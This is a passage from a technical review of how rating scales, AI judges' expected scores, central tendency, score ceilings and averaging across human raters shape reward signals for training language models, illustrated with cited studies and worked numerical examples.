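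*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared more ordinary scales. Twelve graduate students and six AI judges each scored 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. Agreement between the average student and the average judge, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale and 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale. For open-ended chatbot answers, however, agreement was highest on the 0 to 10 scale. Each type of task had only 25 items, so these rankings could easily change with another sample. The measure also falls when a judge is uniformly harsh, although that wouldn't affect the order of responses.

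Counting ties is a more direct test for bunching. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had judges score pairs of responses and used the score to which each judge assigned the highest probability. GPT-4o gave both responses the same score in 17% of pairs on a nine-point scale and 20% on a 99-point scale. For a small Llama model, ties fell from 35% on the nine-point scale to 24% on the 99-point one.

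### The expected score

A language model writes by giving a probability to each possible next piece of text. When a judge writes "4", it has usually given some probability to 3 and 5 as well, and this information disappears if we keep only the 4. The expected score makes use of it, in four steps:

1. The judge reads the prompt, the response and the instructions, up to the point where it would write the score.
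2. Software reads the probability that the judge gives to each permitted score.
3. It divides these probabilities by their total, because a little probability usually goes to text that isn't a score.
4. It multiplies each score by its probability and adds up the results.

If *p*(*s*) is the probability of score *s* after the third step, then

expected score = Σ *s* × *p*(*s*)

Suppose a judge scores the two answers about stale bread, and its most likely score for each is a 4.

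| Response | *p*(2) | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |

The judge came close to giving A a 5 and assigned some probability to a 3 for B. The written scores tie, but A's expected score is 0.7 higher.

Such differences often reflect a real preference. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the expected score picked the better response more often than the most likely score did in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, test and prompt. When GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on the nine-point scale, the expected score was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Girrbach and colleagues found gains of up to five percentage points, even after breaking the ordinary scores' ties at random. The method failed completely for Prometheus, a model built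 for judging, because the model did not follow the instruction to output only a number.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested whether a judge's scores agree with its own pairwise comparisons. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the two conflicted for 23.32% of pairs on an ordinary five-point scale. Expected scores on a 100-point scale reduced this to 14.89%. Some of that drop comes simply from having fewer ties. *TrustJudge* counts a conflict when two responses tie on score but one wins the comparison, so breaking ties at random would remove about half of those conflicts. In 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, the new scores on the five-point scale were closer than the old ones to scores that people had checked. The method clearly makes judges more consistent, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate is weaker.

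The choice of scale still matters. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested five scales, which ran from 1 to 3, 5, 7, 10 or 100, on 30 combinations of dataset and small judge model. Each scale matched the human ranking best in at least one combination, and using the expected score usually worked better than using the most likely one. Choosing a scale for each task by trying all five on a sample of human ratings gave an average rank correlation with people of 0.187 on new data. This was only slightly better than always using 1 to 10, which gave 0.181, while always using 1 to 5 gave 0.149.

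JudgeMoE combines the probabilities that several judges assign to each score before reducing them to one number. A small network sets each judge's weight for a given response, and a formula then merges the probabilities and takes the expected score. Over ten test conditions, the correlation with human ratings averaged 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all six judges had equal weight and 0.341 for the best single judge in each condition. Such panels are limited partly because the judges make similar mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.78 between their errors.

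### When the expected score itself pulls towards the middle

An expected score can reach 5 only if the judge is certain. If the judge gives 70% to a 5, 20% to a 4 and 10% to a 3, the most likely score is 5 but the expected score is 4.6. A judge that gives every score from 1 to 5 the same probability has an expected score of exactly 3. The less certain the judge is, the more its expected score moves toward the middle, and near the ends of the scale uncertainty can only move it in that direction.

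An unsure human rater faces the same trade-off. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected score has the smallest average squared error of any single number if the judge's probabilities are calibrated. Roughly, this means that among responses the judge gives a 70% chance of being a 5, about 70% are 5s. The pull towards the middle is justified when the probabilities are calibrated, but it is stronger than it should be if they are too spread out.

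Using the expected score instead of the most likely one can also change which response wins. Suppose a judge puts nearly all its probability for a plain answer on a 4, giving an expected score of 4.0. For a difficult proof, it gives 40% to a 5, 20% to a 4, 15% to a 3, 10% to a 2 and 15% to a 1, for an expected score of 3.6. The proof has the higher most likely score but the lower expected score. If the probabilities are calibrated, the plain answer is the better choice. But if the judge spreads its probabilities only because it can't evaluate the proof, it will undervalue a correct one, just as an unsure human rater would.

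Some evidence so far supports marking down responses when the judge is unsure. When Wang, Zhang and Choi subtracted a penalty for the risk that a response is worse than expected, GPT-4o's accuracy on one benchmark rose slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4%.

An error in the formula can pull scores toward the middle much more strongly. *TrustJudge* prints a version that applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and 2.72, and even a score with zero probability keeps a large weight. On a scale from 1 to 100, a judge certain of 100 would get an expected score of 51.3, and a judge certain of 1 would get 49.7. The accompanying text describes first converting the probabilities to another form, which would avoid this, so the error may be only in the notation. Anyone who programmed the formula as printed would get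 rewards that hardly differ, though mostly still in the right order.

### Reasoning before scoring

Many judges write an explanation before giving a score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this makes the judge's probability distribution over scores much narrower. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, the typical spread of its scores fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Once a judge has written a paragraph of praise, a high score is almost certain to follow, and the probabilities no longer reflect the chance that it would have written a more critical paragraph.

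With so little spread left, the expected score is nearly the same as the score the judge writes. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used expected scores, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. A small Llama model's accuracy on one benchmark was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed, at 88.0% without and 87.4% with. When judges picked the better response without scoring either, explanations usually helped the smaller models.

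*TrustJudge* tests one model trained specifically to reason, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Its scores and comparisons conflicted for 58.75% of pairs, about twice the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model of the same size. Using expected scores reduced the conflicts only to 49.28%. Wang, Song and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge. But this is one small model, and the judges in both studies are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so neither result shows that reasoning harms a strong judge.

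A developer who wants both reasoning and a spread of scores can run the judge several times and average the results, as NVIDIA did with 32 scores from its generative reward model. The judge can reason differently each time, so the average reflects some of the uncertainty missing from a single score, but this takes many times the compute.

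## What is lost when quality is reported on a short, bounded scale?

People and AI judges both have to turn an opinion into one of a few numbers. Psychologists describe this step with a threshold model. As in the Bayesian account, the rater first forms a noisy impression of the response:

impression = latent quality + noise

The rater then reports a score based on where the impression falls among the cut points. A five-point scale has four cut points. An impression below the lowest gets a 1, one between the lowest and the next gets a 2, and so on up to 5. Raters may not know where their cut points are, and nobody observes them directly.

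In this model, central tendency means that the outer cut points are far from the center, so only an extreme impression gets a 1 or a 5. The table compares three raters whose impressions follow the same bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Rater | Cut points | Share of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s | Chance that two random responses tie | The same for two from the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
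| Even-handed | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 7%, 24%, 38%, 24%, 7% | 27% | 57% |
| Central tendency | −2.4, −0.8, 0.8, 2.4 | 1%, 20%, 58%, 20%, 1% | 42% | 93% |
| Lenient | −3, −2, −1, 0 | 0%, 2%, 14%, 34%, 50% | 39% | 100% |

Two responses tie if both get a 1, both get a 2, and so on, so the chance of a tie is the sum of the squared shares. For the first two raters this gives

0.067² + 0.242² + 0.383² + 0.242² + 0.067² = 0.27

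0.008² + 0.204² + 0.576² + 0.204² + 0.008² = 0.42

Real pairs answer the same prompt and tend to be more alike than two random responses, so they should tie more often than this.

The last column, for responses with impressions above 0.8, is more worrying. The rater with central tendency gives 96% of them a 4, so for this rater the scale effectively ends at 4. Yet a developer who checked only the correlation between impressions and scores would see little wrong, because it is 0.91, compared with 0.95 for the even-handed rater.

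The same model works for AI judges. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fit a version in which the chance of a score of at least *k* is

P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*α*(*θ* − *β*_k))

Here *θ* is latent quality, *β*_k is the cut point below score *k*, and *α* is larger when the judge is less noisy. They point out that a judge using only 3, 4 and 5 reveals only two cut points. Its scores alone can't show where the lower ones are.

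### A squeeze, a coarse scale and a ceiling

Suppose three responses deserve 3.2, 4.0 and 4.8, but a rater multiplies each score's distance from 3 by 0.625, giving 3.125, 3.625 and 4.125. If the scale allows such numbers, no information is lost. The order is the same, the two gaps are still equal, and anyone who knew the proportion could recover the original scores.

On a scale of whole numbers, the three responses get 3, 4 and 4, so the best two tie. Without the squeeze they would have got 3, 4 and 5. The squeeze and the rounding together cause the tie. This rater is the one with central tendency in the table, if an average response deserves a 3 and each standard deviation is worth a point, because keeping 0.625 of the distance and then rounding gives exactly the cut points at ±0.8 and ±2.4.

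Coarse categories erase some small differences in quality. The even-handed rater's inner cut points are 1 apart, so two impressions that differ by 0.4 get different ratings about 40% of the time. When the cut points are 1.6 apart, this drops to 25%. The scale also exaggerates some differences, since a tiny one becomes a full point if it straddles a cut point. These distortions partly even out over a large dataset, because larger differences cross a cut point more often and a reward model learns from thousands of responses.

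A ceiling effect is harder to correct with more data, because every impression above the top cut point gets the same score. *Distorted correlations among censored data* gives the example of an easy problem on a fifth-grade mathematics test. Pupils who know only fifth-grade mathematics earn full marks, as do those who already know sixth-grade material, so the problem can't distinguish between them.

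Some AI judges give most of their ratings at the top of the scale. In *ConVAWG* (2026), a study of synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, four judges gave 171,155 ratings from 1 to 5. Of these, 57.5% were 5s and 89.3% were at least 4. Two ratings drawn at random would match about 44% of the time. The scores could still separate whole systems. On how human the dialogues seemed, one system got a 5 for 50.7% of its dialogues and another for 27.1%. Reward modeling is harder than comparing systems because it requires distinguishing the better of two particular responses.

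A ceiling also makes quality look less predictable than it is. *Mood changes of children and adolescents in dance classes* reports 4,059 ratings of mood after class on a scale from 1 to 7, of which 28.8% were 7s. In an ordinary regression, each extra point of mood before class predicted 0.28 more points afterwards. The estimate was 0.63 in a Tobit model, which treats a 7 as "7 or more". The two models also handled repeated ratings from the same student differently, so the ceiling may not explain the whole difference. A regression reward model trained on capped ratings would have the same problem, and its rewards would flatten near the top.

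Training most needs accurate rewards for the best responses. In the standard theory of RLHF, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(*r*/*β*), where *r* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. If rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and *β* is 0.2, the best fifth of responses makes up 64% of the policy's output. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that reversing the order of the best responses ruins the result once training moves far enough from the starting model, while ranking only the top 10% correctly brings the result close to the best possible.

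A ceiling on scores does less damage than a reversal of their order, because it only ties the best responses. But the reward then no longer favors an excellent response over a merely good one. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves the extreme case for a reward that combines a judge's score with whether a solution works. If the judge gives every response to a problem the same score, the reward ranks them only by how likely they are to work.

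Zhang and Wang's team also tested whether finer distinctions at the top help. They had a language model rewrite scoring rubrics after comparing two responses, then trained a policy on each set of rubrics. The policy trained with the original rubrics beat a reference model on 31.3% of general prompts. This rose to 33.5% with rubrics revised to separate two good responses, and to 36.8% with rubrics revised to separate two great ones.

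### Noise near the end of the scale

Average ratings can move towards the middle even if the rater has no bias. For example, a rater might have accurate cut points at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and impressions that are right on average but contain random error. The table gives this rater's average rating for responses of different quality. A response "worth 6" is better than the scale can express.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Worth 3 | Worth 4 | Worth 5 | Worth 6 |
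|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.84 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.93 | 4.62 | 4.93 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.67 | 4.23 | 4.62 |

As with the clock drawings, rating errors can only lower the score of a response that deserves a 5, the top of the scale, while errors in the middle of the scale go in both directions and cancel out.

The averages keep the right order within each row but may not across rows. A superb response that is hard to judge, worth 6 with a noise of 2, averages 4.62, while a response that is easier to judge, worth 5 with a noise of 0.5, averages 4.84. This is the same reversal as with the plain answer and the technical proof, but here it happens even though the rater makes no adjustment for being unsure.

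Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, use a similar argument to explain why people avoid extreme probabilities. In their model, a person estimates how likely an event is by counting remembered cases, and misreads each case with probability *d*. If the true proportion is *P*, the average estimate is

*P* + *d* − 2*dP*

The formula also fits a judge who marks a response against a list of true-or-false criteria. If the judge has a 10% chance of error on each criterion, a response that meets nine out of ten scores 0.82 on average, one that meets five scores 0.50, and one that meets one scores 0.18. These averages are 0.8 times as far from the middle of the scale as the correct scores, just as if the judge had central tendency.

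Costello and Watts tested the idea by combining people's estimates in ways that should make the errors cancel. For two events, they added the estimated probabilities of each and subtracted the estimates for "both" and "either". The result should be zero under probability theory, and the average was very close to zero even though the separate estimates were biased. That supports noise as an explanation for the bias in probability estimates, though nobody has run the equivalent test on ratings of AI responses.

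Noise and a deliberate pull towards the usual level can operate together. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) derives a formula that distinguishes between the pull towards common values and the push inward from the ends of a bounded range. Near the ends, the push is stronger than the pull.

The ends of the scale also limit how much raters can appear to disagree. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, show that an average can equal the top score only if every rating does. By their formula, the standard deviation of ratings from 1 to 5 can be as high as 2 when they average 3, but only about 0.87 when they average 4.8. Close agreement about excellent responses is therefore partly a result of the scale's upper limit.

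### How many points should a scale have?

Adding points to the scale reduces ties. If the even-handed rater used ten scores, with cut points half as far apart, two random responses would tie 14% of the time instead of 27%. But a finer scale records the noise in the rater's impression as precisely as the quality. Suppose one response is better than another by half a standard deviation. If the noise in each impression has a standard deviation of 0.25, the better response makes the better impression 92% of the time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this happens only 64% of the time, however many points the scale has.

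Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated the threshold model with scales of 2 to 100 points and measured how well the scores recovered the true order. When the noise stayed the same, adding points to the scale helped most up to about four to six. The gains levelled off somewhere between five and ten, and further points did no harm.

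Sun and colleagues then let the noise grow with the number of points, on the theory that people struggle to tell many neighbouring options apart. This produced a best number of points, which was seven, five or four depending on how fast the noise grew. They assumed these growth rates and did not measure them. A rater who finds 100 points too many could also use only five of them and do no worse than on a five-point scale, so adding points need not add noise unless the extra choice confuses or tires people.

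Experiments with people have had broadly similar results. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) had 149 people, mostly students, rate five aspects of the service in a shop or restaurant they knew. Each person rated all five aspects on ten scales with 2 to 11 points and one that ran from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The table shows some of the correlations.

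| Points on the scale | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between first and second answers | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| With a separate overall rating | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

Three points were clearly too few for stable answers, and the 101-point scale was significantly less stable than the eight- and nine-point ones. The five-point scale did not differ significantly from any other on this measure. None of the differences in the second row were significant. People found the longest scales the hardest to use, but they thought the 101-point scale let them express their feelings best.

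Everyone used every scale in one sitting, so people could carry their answers over from one scale to the next. Stable answers are also an imperfect goal, because someone who cautiously avoids 5s on both occasions makes the scores look more reliable, even though a developer would want to remove this habit from reward data.

Simms and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, avoided the carry-over problem by randomly assigning 1,358 students to answer a personality questionnaire using either 2 to 11 response options or a continuous line. Scales with two to five options were less precise, but neither going beyond six options nor using the line improved precision further. The shorter scales were not consistently worse at predicting other measures.

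*Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* (Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues, 2024) found much the same in samples of 893 and 1,213 people. Scores piled up at the ends of the scale more often with two or three options. Shorter scales also looked less reliable, but this difference vanished when the researchers used a statistic designed for ordered categories. The threshold model predicts this result if people judge equally well on every scale and the short ones record less.

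Other work mostly recommends four to seven points. Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, put the minimum at four and found little gain beyond seven. Malhotra, a survey researcher, found seven points more accurate than three, five or nine for questions whose answers run from one opposite to the other, such as dislike to like.

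How many points a scale can usefully have depends on whether raters can use them consistently. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* describes this as a trade-off between signal and noise, in which people differ both in how they interpret the options and in how many they can distinguish. Inconsistent use is sometimes visible in the data. As the underlying quantity rises, each higher score should in turn become the most likely answer. *Rasch analysis of the Meaning in Life Questionnaire among adults* found that the estimated cut points for one set of questions were out of order, which suggested that people couldn't reliably distinguish the options. It recommended reducing the number of options to five or six.

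AI judges don't treat a longer scale as just a finer version of a short one. On a scale from 0 to 5, each step is worth 20 points out of 100, so rounding to a whole number should move a score by at most 10 points. When Kim and colleagues changed the range to 0 to 100, GPT-5-mini's scores moved by more than 10 points for 6.6% of responses to open-ended prompts and 24.2% of responses to prompts with explicit formatting and content instructions. Rounding can't explain those changes if the judge used whole numbers on the short scale.

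For human raters, the evidence for moving from three points to five is stronger than the evidence for moving from five to seven. But most of the questionnaires studied combine answers to several questions, so small losses on each one partly cancel, whereas a reward model may get a single overall rating per response. None of the questionnaire studies counted how often two items tied.

### Does removing the midpoint help?

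Removing the midpoint barely changes the number of ties. If the even-handed rater had four scores, with cut points at −1, 0 and 1, two random responses would tie 28% of the time, compared with 27% on the five-point scale. For the rater with central tendency, cut points at −1.6, 0 and 1.6 reduce the tie rate only from 42% to 40%. Responses that used to share a 3 now share one of the two middle scores.

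Removing the midpoint might improve the ratings if people were using it to avoid deciding. Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024), in *Neither agree nor disagree*, tested this with twelve personality scales. They randomly assigned 2,970 people to a five-point version with a midpoint or a four-point version without one, and had another 1,606 people answer some of the scales in both forms. The five-point version was slightly better. Its average reliability in the randomised groups was 0.83, compared with 0.82 for the four-point version, and the main factor explained 39.3% of the variation in answers instead of 36.4%. But the five-point version also had one more option, so the midpoint itself may not be the cause.

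When the midpoint was missing, more than 90% of the people who had chosen it moved to one of the two mildest answers. Kankaraš and Capecchi take this as a sign that most had used the midpoint properly, to report a position near the middle, but a person with no opinion might also pick a mild answer. Where most people agreed with the statements, those who had chosen the midpoint also tended to move towards agreement, which could reflect a real leaning or just a guess at the usual answer. The midpoint seemed least informative on questions about honesty and treating others well, where some people may have used it to avoid an embarrassing answer.

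Other evidence also gives little support for forcing a choice. *Validation of the German Emotional Contagion Scale* cites a meta-analysis that found scales with an odd number of options more reliable and valid than those with an even number, although its own two studies showed only small differences. Malhotra advises against asking people who choose a clearly labelled midpoint which way they lean.

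All of these studies asked people about themselves or their attitudes, so the results may not carry over to annotators. Removing the midpoint has less effect on a rating form than on a comparison form like NVIDIA's, because an annotator who doesn't want to choose a winner can still give both responses a 3.

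## What does averaging across raters do to the signal?

Developers often collect several ratings of the same response and train on the average. Averaging reduces errors that raters make independently, because one rater's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 for an average of four ratings and 0.2 for an average of 25.

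Averaging does not remove an error that all the raters share. Suppose a response deserves a 5, but every rater halves its distance from the middle of the scale, so that their ratings centre on 4, varying independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. Leaving aside rounding and the end of the scale, the root-mean-square error of the average is 1.41 points with one rater, 1.12 with four and 1.02 with 25. It never falls below 1, however many raters there are. If the shared error changes the order of the responses, for example because all the raters like long answers too much, a larger panel makes the average more likely to put them in the wrong order.

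The same limit applies to panels of AI judges. The six judges in JudgeMoE tend to make similar mistakes. If their errors were equally large, a simple average would reduce the typical error by about 10%, compared with 59% if their errors were independent.

### A 3 that nobody gave

A response that gets a 1 and a 5 has the same average rating as one that gets two 3s. Suppose a model answers a question about stale bread in 600 words. An annotator who wants the chemistry gives the answer a 5, and one who only wants to know where to keep the loaf gives it a 1, so the average of 3 reflects neither annotator's opinion.

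Training on the individual ratings doesn't avoid the problem. For ratings of 1 and 5, a regression reward model minimises

(*r* − 1)² + (*r* − 5)²

which is smallest when *r* is 3. The squared error averages the raters even if the developer doesn't. Graded comparisons can cancel in the same way, and HelpSteer2-Preference left out pairs whose grades averaged to zero.

An average can hide a split among raters. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that the individual helpfulness ratings behind HelpSteer2 lay at least two points apart for 43% of responses, and that 24% of responses had both low and high ratings. Ordinary noise could explain many of these gaps, though. If a response is worth a 3 and each rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, three ratings will span two points or more about 39% of the time.

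Better evidence for real differences of opinion comes from reading the responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators clearly favoured different responses in 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of comparisons with four annotators per pair. They sorted samples of these divided pairs by likely cause, allowing more than one cause for each. In the HelpSteer2 sample, length contributed to 44% of the disagreements, formatting to 32% and errors in the responses to 24%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects taste or an ambiguous prompt rather than carelessness. Their sorting is partly guesswork, since two responses can differ in length without that causing the disagreement. Asking the same annotators again would be a stronger test, because differences in taste should recur, unlike careless mistakes.

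### The rater with the widest range

An average can also contradict the majority. Here three people rate the same two responses.

| Rater | A | B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 2 | 5 | B |
| Narrow range | 4 | 3 | A |
| Narrow range | 4 | 3 | A |
| Average | 3.33 | 3.67 | B |

If one rater scores response B three points above response A, and two others each score A one point above B, then B has the higher average even though most of the raters prefer A. The first rater's three-point gap outweighs the other two gaps combined. Central tendency therefore reduces a rater's influence on the average, and someone who uses half the range of a colleague has, in effect, half the influence.

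Whether B should win depends on why the first rater used a wider range. Perhaps only this rater noticed that A recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, in which case the 2 is deserved. Or perhaps this rater scores everything between 1 and 5 while the others avoid the ends. We can write a rating as

rating = *a* + *c* × opinion

where *a* is the rater's usual level, *c* is how far they stretch their opinions across the scale, and the opinion measures how strongly they like or dislike the response. If we triple *c* and divide the opinion by three, the rating stays exactly the same. The data contain only the product of the two, so they can't show whether the first rater cares more or only stretches the scale more.

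More ratings from the same person can show that a rater consistently uses a wide range of scores, but that rater may really see larger differences between responses. Per-rater standardisation, which gives everyone's ratings the same spread, assumes that the wide range is only a habit.

Political scientists face a similar problem when experts score countries on scales. Marquardt and Pemstein (2017) warn that experts differ in their knowledge and in how they read a scale, so their average may be inaccurate. They investigate item-response models, which estimate how each expert uses the scale and adjust for it. This makes sense if all the experts are trying to report one right answer about a country, but less sense if two annotators want different things from a response.

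Differences in *a*, the rater's usual level, cancel out when the same people rate both responses, but they can reverse the order of the average ratings when different people rate each response.

### More 5s and a lower average

The order can reverse even if all raters use the scale in the same way. For example, in the threshold model with cut points at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, raters' impressions of response C might follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Impressions of response D might have a higher mean, 1.8, but a standard deviation of 2.5, because raters disagree about it much more.

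| Response | Latent mean | Spread | Share of 1s, 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0%, 0%, 2%, 48%, 50% | 4.48 |
| D | 1.8 | 2.5 | 9%, 9%, 12%, 15%, 55% | 3.97 |

D has the higher latent mean and more 5s, but its average rating is half a point lower than C's. Many raters like D far more than a 5 can express, while most of the low opinions count in full. Collecting more ratings makes this misranking more likely. C has the higher average about 94% of the time with 20 ratings of each response, and almost always with 100.

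This example follows the argument of Liddell and Kruschke (2018) in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*. They searched three leading psychology journals for articles that mentioned "Likert" and found that every one that analysed ordinal data had treated the scores as ordinary numbers. The teaching notes *Ordinal Models* put the number of articles at 68. Liddell and Kruschke show that this practice can reverse the order of two groups, hide a real difference or produce a false one. A false difference would appear if C and D both had a latent mean of 1.5 but kept their different spreads, because their average ratings would be 4.48 and 3.83.

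Liddell and Kruschke also report that averaging several ordinal measurements doesn't reduce these problems. This matters for datasets such as UltraFeedback, which averages four aspect scores for each response. If a superb response gets a 5 for each aspect, the average is still 5, because the scale capped all four scores. Averaging might help if the aspects had cut points in different places, because one aspect could then separate responses that tie on another. Liddell and Kruschke recommend fitting a threshold model instead, with a separate mean and spread for each group.

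### Is it wrong to treat ratings as numbers?

Not all statisticians accept this advice. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) points out that the bell curve behind the threshold model is also an assumption, and often a wrong one. Simulations can't settle which method is right, because their designer chooses which assumption holds. The article is about factor analysis, which finds common dimensions behind many questions, and it treats either approach as defensible for items with three to six categories.

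The comparison of C and D can depend heavily on the assumed bell curve. On a scale without an upper limit, the model implies that D's 5s would be worth 6.6 on average and C's only 4.9. This difference is inferred from D's 1s and 2s, not observed directly, because a symmetrical curve wide enough to include them must also extend far above the top cut point. Without that inference, it is hard to justify preferring D from the scores alone. If the other scores kept their usual values, a 5 would have to count as more than 15 for D to have the higher average.

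An older, more practical defence is that tests designed for ordinary numbers also work on ratings and are generally robust. Norman (2010) reached this conclusion in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics*, and *Analyzing and Interpreting Data From Likert-Type Scales* endorses it. This is reassuring for someone comparing two large groups with similar spreads. If C and D had spreads of 1 and 1.25, their averages would be 4.32 and 4.41, which is the right order. But a reward model has to order individual responses, and raters disagree much more about some responses than others.

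*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) takes a middle position, in which researchers check whether a particular analysis's assumptions are plausible instead of forbidding it for a whole type of scale. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) suggest one such check, which compares two groups' shares of ratings at or below each point on the scale. If one group's share is smaller at some points and never larger, that group's ratings are higher in a sense that doesn't depend on the numbers attached to the categories.

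C and D fail this check. C has a smaller share of ratings than D at or below 1, 2 and 3, but a larger share at or below 4. Schnuerch and colleagues give a made-up example in which college students are sadder on average than Marines, but 30% of the Marines are always sad, compared with 20% of the students. In such cases, we can't say which is higher without deciding how much each category matters. A developer who mainly wants to avoid terrible responses could reasonably choose C. The check needs many ratings of each response, but preference datasets usually have one to five.

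### Getting more out of the same raters

A more sophisticated method can extract more information from the same ratings than averaging can. Kagrecha and colleagues tested this with 1,020 questions about social attitudes, which 39 crowdworkers in Thailand answered on an 11-point scale. They split the workers into groups of 20 and 19, then used the answers of some of the 20 to try to predict how the 19 had answered.

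Their baseline, regularised averaging, estimates the share of people who give a score of *y* or lower:

estimate = *γ* × usual share + (1 − *γ*) × share in the sample

The usual share is calculated from all the questions together. The weight *γ* pulls the estimate towards this share, which helps when the sample is small. The alternative was a small neural network trained on questions for which it was given both groups' answers.

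| Scale | How many fewer people the network needed to match regularised averaging |
|---|---|
| 2 points | Almost no saving (about 17 people instead of 18) |
| 5 points | 44% |
| 11 points | 54% |

The network's gain over regularised averaging depends on the number of points on the scale because averaging discards detail in the scores. To estimate the share of people who give a 3 or lower, regularised averaging uses only whether each person in the sample did so, so it treats a 4 and a 5 alike. The network uses the actual scores and can learn what they imply about other people. For instance, a 4 from someone who is usually harsh suggests that many others would give a 5. On a two-point scale, averaging discards nothing because each answer is already a yes or no.

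For reward models, the relevant quantity is usually the share of people who prefer one response to another. When Kagrecha and colleagues changed the target to a quantity of this kind, the reduction in ratings needed fell to 29% on a five-point scale and 36% on an eleven-point scale. The network also needs extra raters for its training questions. In their worked example with 10,000 items, the network uses 160,000 scores, 20% fewer than the 200,000 used by regularised averaging.

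The experiment suited the network because the same people answered every question, so it could learn each person's habits. In a dataset like HelpSteer3-Preference, where only a few of the many annotators judge each pair, most combinations of annotators will be new to the network. Kagrecha and colleagues leave open how well the method would work with so many missing answers. They also created the shorter scales by merging answers from the 11-point scale, and people answering directly on a five-point scale might behave differently.

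### What one reward hides about a divided group

Even a perfect aggregator loses some information if it must return a single number. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they followed. The reward model has to combine these contexts into one reward, and how it does so depends on the loss function.

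With enough data, a regression reward model learns the average rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model instead orders responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is its chance of being preferred to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

They illustrate the difference with an assistant that advises students on college applications and can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families, and all users rate its answers out of 10.

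| Answer | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average rating | Share who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 7 | 10 | 7.6 | 20% |
| Leaves it out | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 80% |

A regression reward model would favour mentioning the grant, and a Bradley-Terry reward model would favour leaving it out. The average looks better here because it reflects how much the grant matters to the students who need it, but this works only if their ratings show that. If the low-income students avoided the ends of the scale and gave an 8 and a 4 instead, both answers would average 7.2.

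An average lets people with strong feelings, like the low-income students, outweigh a mildly opposed majority. It gives the same extra weight to people who merely write extreme numbers, like the wide-range rater. Comparisons prevent this because they record only which response a rater prefers, not how strongly. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even an unlimited number of comparisons can't always reveal which response has the higher average value to people. Averaging and comparisons agree under some conditions, for example if people's opinions vary around the average in the same bell-shaped way for every response. Disagreement among people makes the two methods give different results mainly when some responses are more divisive than others.

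*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats every other one head-to-head. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average chance of winning is 60%. B wins 40% of the time against A and always beats C, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest reward. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of responses equally often and that the model can give each response any reward. Real datasets usually contain only a few responses to each prompt, so the result describes reward models only approximately.

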